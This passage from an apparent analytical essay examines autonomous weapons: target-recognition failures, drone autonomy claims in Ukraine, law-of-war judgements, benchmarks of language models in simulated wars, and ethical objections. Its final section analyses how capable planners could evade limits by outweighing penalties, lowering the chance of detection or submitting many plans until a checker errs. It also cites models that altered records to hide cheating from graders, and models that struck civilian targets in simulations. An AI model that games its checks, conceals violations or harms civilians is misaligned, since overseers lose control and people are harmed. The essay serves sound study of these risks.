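The largest drop comes from *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026). Shaya used synthetic aperture radar, which makes pictures of the ground through cloud and at night. His network correctly named 99.1% of the vehicles in MSTAR, a standard collection of pictures of ten military vehicle types. He then blanked out the middle of every picture, including the vehicle, and trained and tested the network on the thin frame of ground that was left. It still got 73.3% right, where guessing would give 10%. Something in the ground differed between vehicle types, and the network could use that instead of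 the vehicle.

Such a shortcut stops working when the ground changes. Shaya tested this on a newer collection of pictures of 40 civilian vehicle types. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the collection, notes that most earlier ones come from simple scenes. He trained his network on pictures from sandstone and bare soil, where its accuracy reached 96.8%. On pictures from a factory, a town and woodland, accuracy fell to 22.8%. Hiding the background raised this to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the network. But the network that never saw the background still did far worse in the new scenes than in the old ones, so most of the loss must have other causes.

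Naming one of 40 civilian models is harder than telling a tank from a car, and a weapon doesn't need to tell two makes of van apart, so 22.8% is not a measure of a weapon's accuracy. The result is better evidence of how much a test score depends on the ground used for testing. A developer who had tested only on the first two kinds of ground would have reported nearly 97% in good faith.

Recognition also gets worse as the viewing angle moves away from the angles in the training pictures. Shaya's networks averaged 57% accuracy when the nearest training pictures were taken from 15 degrees away, and 26% at 45 degrees. He then gave a network pictures at the test angle for 30 of the vehicle types but not for the other ten. With a gap of 45 degrees, it recognised the ten only 9% of the time and labelled almost 90% of their pictures as one of the 30. Under the older idea of a target library, as CNAS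 puts it, a weapon will not attack an object that isn't in the library. That works only if the software can detect that the object isn't there. Shaya's networks had to choose one of the 40 names, so a weapon with a sensible threshold for accepting a match might do better. He suggests comparing the viewing angle, which the system always knows, with the angles in the library and passing the image to an analyst when the gap is large. A weapon that has lost contact with its analysts would have to hold its fire instead.

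A weapon's own scores may not fall enough to warn that it has met unfamiliar conditions. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that common methods of estimating a radar detector's performance from its own outputs tend to overestimate it once conditions have changed. The paper proposes a better estimate, which compares the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in its training data. That could help, although the mix of vehicles on a real road may differ from the training data for innocent reasons.

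Weather has a similar effect. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues tested how well networks that match pictures with text could classify 18 types of military vehicle. They covered the pictures with increasing amounts of simulated snow and measured the average share of its original accuracy that each network kept. Training the last layer of one network on a few pictures of each vehicle raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%, but the share it kept in snow fell from 54% to 36%. Multiplying these figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before the training and 32% after it. A developer who tested only in clear weather would have seen a gain of 32 percentage points and missed that the gain in snow was about 2.

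Camouflage and damage change the vehicle itself. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle. On a combined measure of how well it named and located vehicles, it scored 86.6 out of 100 for those without camouflage and 56.8 for those under foliage, netting and similar covers, even though a person could still clearly see most of the camouflaged ones. Battle damage presumably causes errors too. A tank that has lost its turret may no longer match its profile, while a burnt-out one may still match and be struck again.

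Some people build weapons with free software. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested freely downloadable detectors on military recordings from France and Norway. The best scored about 30 out of 100, and on a stricter measure none scored above 10 for small objects seen from the air. Part of the shortfall is harmless, because a detector loses points for drawing a box that leaves out a tank's gun barrel. They concluded that training on military pictures is still crucial. They also counted tanks, vans and cars as a single class of "vehicle", so even a perfect score would not have shown whether a detector can distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. An army that trains detectors on its own pictures should do much better, but an armed group with commercial drones might not.

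### What drones in Ukraine do

The war in Ukraine is the main source of battlefield evidence, and nearly all of it comes from the two armies, their suppliers or journalists quoting them. The best-documented function is "target lock", which takes over at the end of a flight when jamming or a steep dive cuts the link to the pilot. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* reports a description that Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, gave Business Insider. The pilot finds the target and marks it on the camera image, and the software follows it until impact. Zhluktenko also said that all the systems now on the battlefield have a human in the loop "to a large extent".

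A drone with target lock is therefore closer to a homing missile than to an autonomous weapon, as long as its software cannot pick another target. It can still hit the wrong thing if the tracker slips onto a similar vehicle nearby. But it doesn't have to find twenty targets among a thousand vehicles, so the rarity of targets hardly affects how often it is wrong.

Official and commercial descriptions go further, and some are ambiguous. The Ukrainian defence ministry says the guidance system of F-Drones' LITAVR drone "identifies the target" and flies the drone to it. This could mean the drone finds a target or recognises one the pilot has already chosen. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* gives the second interpretation, and describes the TFL-1, a guidance module that the company The Fourth Law sells for various drones, in the same way.

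Ukraine's account of Operation Spider's Web, its attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, seems to describe more than target lock. Ukraine says that drones which lost their signal used AI to follow a planned route, and that their warheads armed automatically when they detected targets. If this is accurate, the location did much to keep the drones from hitting the wrong targets, because nearly everything on a military airfield that looks like a military aircraft is one.

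Some reports describe drones that choose targets. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade spoke in March about the Bumblebee drone, from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), its software can pick out a target from a database and complete the attack with or without a pilot. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says that AI selects targets in practically every Ukrainian video of long-range strikes on Russian supply lines. But a video doesn't show whether a person or AI chose the target, and the expert's claim fits poorly with Zhluktenko's.

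Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* describes Russian drones and missiles that lock on automatically and keep going after they lose their link. It also cites Ukrainian intelligence reports of new ones that search for and choose targets themselves. Those reports may well be right, but Ukraine is a party to the war. The study also traces Russian patents for recognising military equipment automatically, which show what engineers are trying to build.

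The most serious claim is that a Russian Molniya drone used AI to choose its own target when it struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three people. LB.ua attributes this to an analysis of the wreckage but doesn't name who carried it out. It makes the claim in its introduction to an interview with an employee of The Fourth Law, which sells drone guidance. Investigators could learn from wreckage that the drone carried recognition software, but they would probably need its flight records to show that the software picked this particular petrol station. If the claim is true, the software may have mistaken something for a military target, or somebody may have put petrol stations in its target profile. In the second case, the rule would have failed, and better recognition would only have made the strike more reliable.

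There is strong public evidence that terminal guidance is widely used on targets that people have chosen. The evidence for autonomous target selection is much weaker, and none of these accounts includes a false alarm rate.

The war also shows a weakness in geographic limits, because both sides jam the satellite navigation that weapons use to find their position. One of UNN's experts warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could accumulate an error and endanger friendly forces or civilians. Zhluktenko says some drones now find their way by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps, a method that Molfar and AIN trace to American cruise missiles of the 1980s. This solves much of the problem where the ground has distinct features, but less over snow, open water or a town flattened by shelling.

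### Errors that better AI can and cannot remove

Progress will probably fix many of these failures. Stein and colleagues used a generative image editor to add artificial camouflage to some of their training pictures, and the detector's score on vehicles with real camouflage rose from 56.8 to 69.9, with no loss on other vehicles. This recovered nearly half of the drop without adding any photographs of camouflaged vehicles to the training set. Larger networks also help. In one family that van Woerden and colleagues tested, going from 90 million to 1.88 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) raised accuracy on clear pictures from 70.5% to 88.5%, and the share of accuracy that remained in snow, rain and other obstructions rose from 56% to 77%. Arguments for limits that depend on machines being unable to recognise a tank in bad weather will therefore probably fail in time.

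Other errors remain however good the software is, because the sensors never pick up the information needed to tell a target from a non-target. If a tarpaulin hides the assault troops in their pickup, and the weapon's camera shows it as identical to the farmer's, any classifier must give the two vehicles the same score and so mark both or neither. When it marks both, s and f are equal, and the formula reduces to p. If two pickups in a hundred carry troops, 98% of the strikes hit farmers. A better classifier could at most detect that the image is ambiguous and hold fire.

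The boundary between these two kinds of error can move, mainly when the sensors change or the weapon watches for longer. A heat sensor might pick up a dozen bodies under the tarpaulin. A drone that watched the pickup for an hour might see it stop at a trench. Cheap weapons tend to lack such sensors and the ability to watch for that long. Distance also limits what a weapon can identify. A vehicle that covers only a few pixels may be a tank or a lorry, and no software can recover detail that the camera never recorded. A government that wants fewer mistakes of this kind would often do better to pay for a second sensor, or to shrink the search area, than to wait for a better model.

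### An enemy who adapts

Unlike snow, an enemy tries to deceive, and can use AI to do so. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) recalls old deceptions such as dummy tanks and mock airbases, and argues that generative AI could now fake pictures of military equipment without any physical decoy. Such pictures could corrupt the intelligence a commander uses to decide where to send a drone, and so undermine the limit of place, though they would not affect the drone's own camera. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses image editing, the same kind of tool that Stein and colleagues used for defence, to design camouflage that blends a vehicle into nearby grass or buildings and defeats detectors.

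The danger to civilians depends on which way the deception works. A dummy tank makes a non-target look like a target, so the attacker wastes a munition, but usually nobody gets hurt unless the enemy has placed the dummy next to houses. A missile launcher disguised as a refrigerated lorry makes a target look civilian. Once an army has lost soldiers to such lorries, its commanders will want to add lorries to the target profile or lower the threshold. Either change would put every real refrigerated lorry in the area at risk.

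Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied this second kind of deception at sea, from the perspective of a port that has to identify the hostile boat. Houthi forces in Yemen have attacked ships with explosive drone boats disguised as fishing boats, some with dummies on board. In digital tests, patterns printed on the hull hid a boat from the camera software in up to 29% of attempts, but they did not make the software label a hostile boat as harmless in any of the 420 configurations he tried. Plain physical disguise can cause that mislabelling without any AI. It also defeats the usual cross-check, an alarm for any radar track without a matching camera detection, because the camera software does detect the boat but labels it a fishing boat.

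His answer is to check whether the boat moves like the type it appears to be. In simulated attacks, boats posing as pleasure craft ran straight at the port at 15 to 20 knots. A check on how fast they were closing in flagged 94 to 95% of them, while a simple check on speed flagged 12%. An attacker can escape both checks by moving slowly enough, but then needs about half an hour to cover the last six nautical miles. This is a real gain for the defender, and it suggests that deception won't always keep pace with recognition, because faking a boat's behaviour, unlike repainting it, means giving up speed.

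Using both checks together, Reifschneider's system wrongly flagged 4.9% of all harmless traffic and 12.3% of pleasure craft. If one pleasure craft in a thousand were an attacker, fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be hostile, even if the checks caught every attack. That is good enough for sending out a patrol boat, but a weapon that fired on every alert would almost always hit a harmless boat.

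## Judging doubt, surrender and excessive harm

A weapon could correctly identify everything in view, such as a man, a rifle and a pair of raised hands, and still be unable to determine whether it may fire. The law of war also requires attackers to judge whether a civilian has joined the fighting, whether a fighter has stopped, and whether a strike on a lawful target would harm too many bystanders. These judgements depend on people's intentions and the target's value, which no sensor measures directly.

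### Civilians who join in

Additional Protocol I protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", but it doesn't define a direct part. The Red Cross's 2009 interpretive guidance, which is influential but not binding, sets three tests for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm the other side's military operations or to hurt protected people, the harm must follow directly from the act, and the act's purpose must be to support one side against the other. A civilian who drives ammunition to a gun position at the front meets the tests, but one who drives it from a factory to a port does not. To distinguish the two, a machine watching the lorry would have to infer where it was going, which might be possible with a map and enough time.

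A harder case is a man standing on a flat roof with a phone to his ear while an enemy armoured column drives past. Soldiers may shoot him if he is giving its position to an artillery crew, because he is then taking a direct part in hostilities, but not if he is telling his wife which road to avoid. A civilian who was spotting for the artillery regains his protection once he puts the phone away and goes down to dinner, at least if he doesn't belong to an armed group. A camera records much the same scene in either case, and a human sniper with only a rifle scope would have no more to go on. An intercepted call or a record of shells landing after each of his earlier calls might settle the matter. Better AI could help a lot with this kind of evidence if the weapon had access to it.

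Under the Protocol, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one, and the 2009 guidance extends the presumption to doubt about whether a civilian is taking part in hostilities. Soldiers apply this rule without a numerical threshold for doubt, but engineers have to choose one for the software, and the law doesn't specify it. In the earlier example of rare targets, a third of the vehicles that the weapon marked as military were civilian, which surely amounts to doubt. It is less clear whether one in twenty would. Two armies could choose very different thresholds and both claim to have built in the presumption.

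The weapon also has to detect its own uncertainty. If its software reports high confidence even in unfamiliar conditions, as many of the radar detectors described earlier would, it may never flag doubt, and the presumption would then protect nobody.

### Fighters who stop

The Protocol forbids attacks on anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". It also protects people who are unconscious, or so badly wounded or sick that they cannot defend themselves. People in either group lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. Running away does not in itself count as surrender, and a wounded soldier who keeps shooting remains a lawful target.

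Much of this looks learnable, since raised hands, dropped rifles and white cloths are visible patterns that engineers could train a network to recognize, as they do with tanks. But the network would have to recognize surrenders unlike any in its training data, which would occur partly because no treaty sets a signal for surrendering to a drone. It would also have to judge what a wounded person can still do, which is harder than detecting a wound.

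Suppose a drone finds a soldier lying in a shell crater. His trouser leg is dark with blood, a rifle is half under his body, and his right hand is moving inside his jacket. He is protected if he is too badly hurt to fight and is reaching for a tourniquet, but not if he is reaching for a grenade. An enemy soldier walking up to the crater may have to shoot before the hand comes out. A drone can wait and see, because waiting puts only a machine at risk. This advantage depends on what the operators want. A cheap drone with four minutes of battery left cannot wait long, and its commander may prefer a strike to a wasted drone.

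### Excessive harm

To apply the proportionality rule, a machine would have to estimate how many people are nearby and what the blast would do to them. Software can already help with that. The machine would then have to put a value on what the Protocol calls the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" and compare it with the deaths, although the two have no common unit.

The value of a target may also depend on facts that no sensor near it can detect. Suppose an ammunition depot beside a block of flats supplies enemy guns that would fire on troops in an offensive planned for the next morning. The commander of the attacking side judges that ten expected civilian deaths would not be excessive and launches an autonomous weapon at the depot. An hour later, headquarters postpones the offensive by a month. Nothing at the site has changed, but the military advantage has shrunk and the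 strike may now be unlawful. To take this into account, the weapon would need information about the plan and an update when it changed. A communications link good enough to provide that update could also be used to consult a person.

Armies do use numbers in decisions about excessive harm. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* cites a report that in Afghanistan in 2008, an urban strike with an expected toll of 35 non-combatants went as high as the US Secretary of Defense for approval. The number only determined who had to judge the strike. A weapon programmed to allow any strike below that number would accept 34 deaths for even a trivial target. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting*, which traces the quantifying of such decisions back to the Vietnam War, warns that relying too heavily on computational models could displace judgement of the context and make civilian harm seem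 normal. That danger is greatest when a number authorises strikes. A coded ceiling that can only forbid strikes would be a useful limit, as long as the weapon can count the people in a targeted building.

Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue in *Testing the Limits* that when technology makes additional precautions feasible, it can also raise the legal standard by which an attack is judged. If an army has a drone that could watch a block of flats for an hour before a strike, it may no longer be enough for the commander to consult last week's photographs.

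### Literal machines and frightened soldiers

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, has long argued that machines lack the understanding these judgements need. He objects not only to poor cameras but also to coding a rule that the Protocol leaves open. It defines civilians only as people who are not combatants, so programmers have no positive description to work from, and he argues that machines don't have the common sense to fill the gap. His examples are children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. A soldier who understood either scene would know not to shoot, but a machine might detect only weapons and fighters.

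Sharkey made this argument before general-purpose models existed, and it is weaker now. A current model could probably recognise a burial in a picture. Researchers would need to run experiments to find out whether a model would use that understanding reliably when choosing targets.

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, does not require autonomous weapons to be perfect. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, an essay that defends him, says his main point is a comparison with the average human soldier. Arkin relied mainly on an Iraq War study by the US Army Surgeon General's office, and the essay calls the number of war crimes that soldiers admitted or saw but did not report "staggering". A robot feels no fear, hunger or tiredness, and no anger over a dead friend. Since it need not protect itself, it can hold fire when there is doubt.

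One of Arkin's scenarios, like Sharkey's example, involves a funeral, with Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. A governor with the cemetery on its list of protected places would hold fire without understanding mourning. A geographic limit can therefore sometimes substitute for that understanding, but it would fail if the fighters buried their dead in an orchard that wasn't on the list.

The essay's real-world example is the October 2015 attack in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in which an American gunship hit a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières and killed 42 people. The essay contends that a drone built to Arkin's design "simply would not have fired at the hospital", because its rules would typically list hospital coordinates and forbid fire on anything showing a red cross. A human could still have overridden the drone's refusal to fire.

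The American military's own investigation makes this less certain. It found that the crew had taken off early without the list of protected sites, and that a communications failure kept them from receiving it in flight. They then mistook the hospital for a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. A drone that took off with an empty list would have had no coordinates to check and would have had to recognise the hospital from its markings at night. The example supports a narrower but still useful claim that engineers can build a weapon that will not arm without the list, whereas a crew in a hurry can leave without it.

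The essay accepts that nobody can write a rule for every situation and proposes adding neural networks that learn moral habits from experience, much as children do. Arkin objects that such a network could not justify its choices and that its operator could not reliably predict them. The essay replies that people are unpredictable too and often make up their reasons afterwards. That point about people is fair, but relying on learned habits gives up much of the governor's appeal, because lawyers can't inspect a habit before launch as they can a list of prohibitions.

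Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, thinks most critics compare machines with an imaginary person who sees the battlefield accurately, reasons well, controls anger and fear, and acts accordingly. He cites decades of psychological research showing how biases, emotion and physical limits distort decisions, especially in danger. Critics also say that machines lack compassion. Heller answers that complying with the law doesn't require it, and that stress and anger do more harm in combat than compassion prevents. He concludes that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers do.

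Heller is right that a weapon which wrongly kills some surrendering soldiers could still be an improvement if people would have killed more of them. But evidence of human weakness doesn't show how well machines judge. His forecast depends on better judgment of context as well as better sensors, and the experiments with language models come closest to testing that judgment.

### Language models in simulated wars

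Shoker and Dorsey write that the United States used large language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran. They also say that AI companies leave out international law and military decision support when they test whether a model is safe enough to sell. Most of the published evidence comes from academic researchers' tests on simulated decisions.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Toby Drinkall tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in a fictional air conflict. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. On each turn, each country chose three actions from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to missile strikes. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and counted strikes on purely civilian targets.

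LLaMA-3.1 struck at least one civilian target in 66.7% of its simulations and averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation. GPT-4o did so in about a third of its simulations, with an average of 1.50 strikes, and Gemini-2.5 in 16.7%, with an average of 0.90. The region made little difference. The expected deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, although these estimates use rough averages from past attacks.

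The menu described the targets in words such as "refugee camp" and "civilian hospital", so none of this was a failure to recognise them. However, the percentages make the behaviour sound more frequent than it was. Six countries making three choices on each of 14 turns produce 252 actions, so Gemini-2.5 chose a civilian strike about once in 280 actions and LLaMA-3.1 about once in 73. Drinkall acknowledges that the menu may also have encouraged violence, since half of its entries were strikes. He also had no human players for comparison.

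GPT-4o did much better on a simpler test, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American military rules. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 shared the top score of 95.4%, and the weakest model scored 81.1%. One question describes a strike that will probably cause 15 civilian casualties and offer a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the strike may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer without judging whether 15 casualties would be excessive, which a commander would need to know. Claude, GPT and Gemini models wrote the questions, and the study tested models from the same three families on them, though people checked every question.

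*From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) tested whether eight models would refuse 322 requests that openly broke the law of war, such as requests for help attacking civilians. Most of the models refused over 90% of them, and GPT-4o was among those that refused over 98%, according to the summary in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025). The models complied more often when prompts used technical language or asked for code. GPT-4o could pick the right rule from a list and refuse an openly criminal request, yet it bombed a plainly civilian target in a third of Drinkall's simulations.

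*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models. Its 136 scenarios are based on conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places hidden, and contain legal problems such as human shields and military targets close to protected buildings. The researchers asked nine models to plan an operation and scored each on the share of these problems it handled lawfully. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0%, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0%. Three large open models scored between 75.6% and 82.2%, and three small ones between 31.0% and 38.5%. The most common violation was disproportionate force, at 38% of the total. The models usually went wrong because they failed to identify a legal constraint, and they seldom ignored one they had identified. Asking them to reason in writing first raised scores by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points.

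The small models matter because a drone that has lost its link can use only what runs on board. Engineers often compress models to fit such hardware, and the strongest compression in the tests cut the lawful share for Llama-3.2-3B from 31.0% to 7.5%. The compressed model still took 17 seconds to decide, while Li and colleagues set the tactical limit at five. A weapon carrying such a model could receive a commander's order in plain English but be almost unable to apply the law to it.

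An attacker who must treat doubtful cases as civilian needs to become more cautious when information is missing or contradictory. When Li and colleagues removed 60% of the sentences in a scenario, Claude Opus 4.6's score for tactical quality fell from 0.84 to 0.52. The models generally did not become more cautious or ask for more information, and tended instead to rely on whatever was easy to compare, such as the number of troops on each side. Given contradictory reports, they often chose one and ignored the other.

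One reason for caution about these figures is that the three models used as judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among those tested, although they marked against checklists written by military lawyers. In a check on 27 scenarios, models using the checklists agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time on average, so a gap of three or four points between two leading models may mean little. Li and colleagues also date their tests to January and February 2026, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5.4 Pro until March. The gap between large and small models is too wide for these problems to explain.

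Developers have since replaced all the leading models in these experiments, including the three from Drinkall's study and the three at the top of Li and colleagues' table. The newer models may well do better, since within a single test the more capable models broke the law less often. But capability doesn't guarantee restraint. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of countries in a nuclear crisis. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and the taboo on nuclear weapons did not stop them from escalating. The study was about strategy and did not score the models against the law of war.

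These results partly support Sharkey, because models with plenty of general knowledge still misjudged situations that soldiers would have to get right. They don't refute Arkin, because none of the studies tested human officers on the same scenarios, so we can't tell whether 92% is better or worse than a tired officer would score.

### Objections to a perfectly accurate weapon

The objection that machines judge badly is empirical, so better machines could overcome it. Machines should improve fastest at recognizing surrender and wounds, because many of the signs are visible. Judging whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities also depends on access to evidence such as intercepted calls. Proportionality is the hardest problem, because someone has to decide how much weight to give a civilian life against a military gain. A more capable machine could apply a given weighting more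 consistently, but people would still disagree about whether it was right.

Other objections would apply even to a machine that made none of these mistakes. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, built his on human dignity:

1. Killing is so grave that a person must decide afresh in each case whether to do it.
2. A machine can't do justice to that decision, even if it is more accurate than people, because it has no morality and cannot die.
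3. People killed by machines therefore die without anyone having considered whether they should, which violates their dignity.

Peter Asaro, an American philosopher, makes a related argument by comparing war with the courts. He argues that most of us would object to a state that executed people without a human judge, even if its software convicted exactly the right people. He thinks due process includes having a person consider whether the rule fits the case, and that a decision to kill in war requires the same.

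Heller replies that an autonomous weapon doesn't decide anything, because it only executes targeting rules that people gave it. The people who chose the types of target made the decision to kill. He also thinks the argument depends on a romantic picture of war in which most killing happens face to face. A gunner who shells a trench from fifteen kilometres away has not considered the men in it one by one, and few people think this alone makes artillery wrong.

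The reply about artillery is a serious problem for Heyns's first premise. The reply about rules works well for a drone programmed with a fixed profile of a tank, but less well for a general-purpose model that follows an order in ordinary language, because the model itself determines who the order covers. Heller approvingly quotes the view that such a machine remains an instrument of its makers and users even when nobody could have foreseen what it would do. That may be enough to hold them responsible, but it doesn't show that anyone considered the life of the person killed. On this point, the dignity argument gets stronger as machines do more of the interpreting.

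The dignity argument could also lead to more bystander deaths, if accurate machines would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. A family living next to the target would presumably prefer the machine. Some of these deaths could be avoided, because the argument doesn't apply to machines that shoot down missiles or destroy empty vehicles. But anyone who accepts the argument has a reason to keep the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, however good machines become at recognising targets.

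The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that fighting a war justly requires someone we can fairly hold responsible for each death. He finds no such person when a highly autonomous weapon does the killing. The programmers couldn't predict what a learning system would do and may have warned the army about that. The commander didn't choose the particular target, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong. He has since also argued that using them violates the respect owed to the humanity of one's enemies, a view close to Heyns's.

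The best reply is that a commander who knowingly launches an unpredictable weapon can fairly be held responsible for that choice. Heller adds that, for criminal responsibility, autonomous weapons don't differ significantly from human soldiers, whose conduct their commanders can't fully predict either. One difference seems to remain, which is that a court can try a soldier but not a drone. But the law often leaves even human errors unpunished. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* describes a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, as a violation of the law of war, but argues that a conviction of any American personnel is unlikely because international criminal law requires intent here and does not punish negligence. That could change if such errors became so frequent that commanders could no longer call them unforeseen.

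Language models may make responsibility harder to assign. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) argues that when a model interprets the rules, including the rule about when to consult a person, users are less able to make justified judgements about what it does. That makes it harder to blame them fairly. A government can partly address this by naming in advance an officer who must answer for every strike, but that is fair only if the officer can understand and restrict what the weapon will do.

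Unlike the dignity argument, the argument from responsibility is much weaker against a weapon that never makes mistakes. Courts and families mostly want someone to answer for wrongful deaths. The weapon would cause such deaths only when a person gave it a wrongful order, and that person would be the obvious one to blame.

Heller finds a different objection most persuasive: replacing soldiers with machines makes it easier for a democratic government to go to war, because fewer of its own people die. He adds that weapons accurate enough to spare foreign civilians would lower the barrier further, although he notes that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

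## Whether a more capable system obeys the limit

A weapon might identify everything correctly, handle every doubtful case well, and still attack something outside its limit because that is the easiest way to complete its mission. Narrow software rarely fails this way because it doesn't plan. A homing missile, for example, cannot work out that ignoring its target profile would get better results. The problem begins with software that is given a goal and searches for ways to reach it, such as a program directing a group of drones or a general-purpose model planning a day of strikes.

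Suppose a commander orders a more capable system to destroy the enemy's mobile air-defence radars. It is allowed to attack only radars, and only those east of a river. Several radars then cross to the west bank. The system could report that it can't finish the job, wait for the radars to come back, or find some way to hit them where they are. Its choice depends largely on how its designers built in the limit.

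### Three designs

An outside limit is a device or program that the planning software doesn't control. It may be physical, like a fuel tank too small for a drone to reach the river, or it may be a second program that blocks any proposed attack that breaks a rule, as Arkin's ethical governor does.

A penalty is part of the system's goal. The system gives each plan points for its military value, subtracts points if it breaks the limit, and carries out the plan with the highest total.

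A model learns a limit through practice tasks in training, where developers reward it for succeeding within the limit and penalise it for going outside. Once in use, the model acts on whatever habits the training has left in it and no longer calculates any penalty.

A physical restriction is the hardest kind of limit for a clever planner to get around, since no plan can make fuel for thirty kilometres last for sixty. But a small fuel tank only limits how far the drone can fly, so an ambulance ten kilometres away is as exposed as a radar. Limits that distinguish between targets within range need a checking program, a penalty or training, and a more capable planner can undermine each in a different way.

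### When breaking the limit pays

Suppose the radar-hunting system gets 10 points for each radar it destroys and loses 100 for any strike outside its limit. No single radar on the west bank is worth the penalty. Then the system calculates that destroying a civilian telephone exchange on that bank would make fifteen radars useless, because the exchange connects them to their missile batteries. If the scoring counts this as destroying fifteen radars, the strike earns 150 points and loses 100, for a net gain of 50, compared with only 20 for lawfully hitting two radars on the east bank.

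The designers set the penalty at 100 because that was larger than any gain from breaking the limit that they had thought of. A more capable planner finds more such gains, including ones nobody thought of, so a penalty that kept one generation of software within its limit may not be enough for the next.

Raising the penalty can stop the system from attacking even permitted targets, because navigation drift and recognition errors give almost every real attack some small chance of breaking the limit. If the penalty is a million points and the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 100 points, so the system will never fire at a radar worth 10. With an infinite penalty, it would attack only if it were completely certain of staying within the limit. Designers could instead exclude every plan whose estimated chance of breaking the limit is above, say, 1 in 1,000, and ignore smaller risks. That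 is sensible, but the limit then depends on an estimate that may be wrong.

A penalty also lowers the system's score only if the scoring detects the violation. If G is the extra value gained by breaking the limit, P the penalty, and d the chance of detection, then breaking the limit raises the expected score whenever G is greater than dP. The system can therefore improve its score by lowering d. In its technical report on a July 2026 incident (described below under learned limits), OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter records so that an automatic grader would not notice they had cheated. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used. A weapon system that wrote its own strike reports, and was scored on them, would have a better chance of hiding its violations.

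### Searching for a plan that passes

A separate check never weighs the limit against military value, so a large gain can't override the limit. The check can still make mistakes, and it has more chances to make them when a planner proposes more plans.

Let q be the chance that the check wrongly approves an unlawful plan, and N the number of unlawful plans that the planner submits. The check blocks any one of them with probability 1 − q, and blocks all of them with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore:

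1 − (1 − q)^N

| Chance q of approving an unlawful plan | N = 10 | N = 1,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 10% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

With the check in the top row, a planner that submits ten unlawful plans per mission gets at least one through in about one mission out of a hundred, while a planner that submits a thousand does so in nearly two missions out of three. An army that tested the check with its old planning software would have had no reason to expect this increase.

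The formula assumes that the check's errors are independent, but they usually won't be, as with repeated looks at the same vehicle. A thousand variants of a strike on the telephone exchange differ only in timing and approach, and the check might well block or approve them all for the same reason. They would then count as one attempt, and the chance of a mistake would stay near 1 in 1,000. This correlation between errors helps less over a long campaign, because once a planner has found one kind of unlawful plan that passes, it can use that kind again on every later mission.

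The other assumption is that the planner favours an unlawful plan that passes the check. Planners choose the approved plan with the highest score, and an unlawful plan may score highest because the limit rules out attacking something valuable. If the system instead chose at random from one unlawful and fifty lawful approved plans, it would choose the unlawful one about 2% of the time.

This can happen even if the system isn't trying to cheat. Suppose the check approves a strike only if it is estimated to kill fewer than three civilians, and the estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. A planner that searches a thousand possible strikes for the most valuable ones that pass will tend to pick those whose estimates are too low. The estimates might be accurate on average across all thousand strikes and still be badly wrong for the ten that the system carries out.

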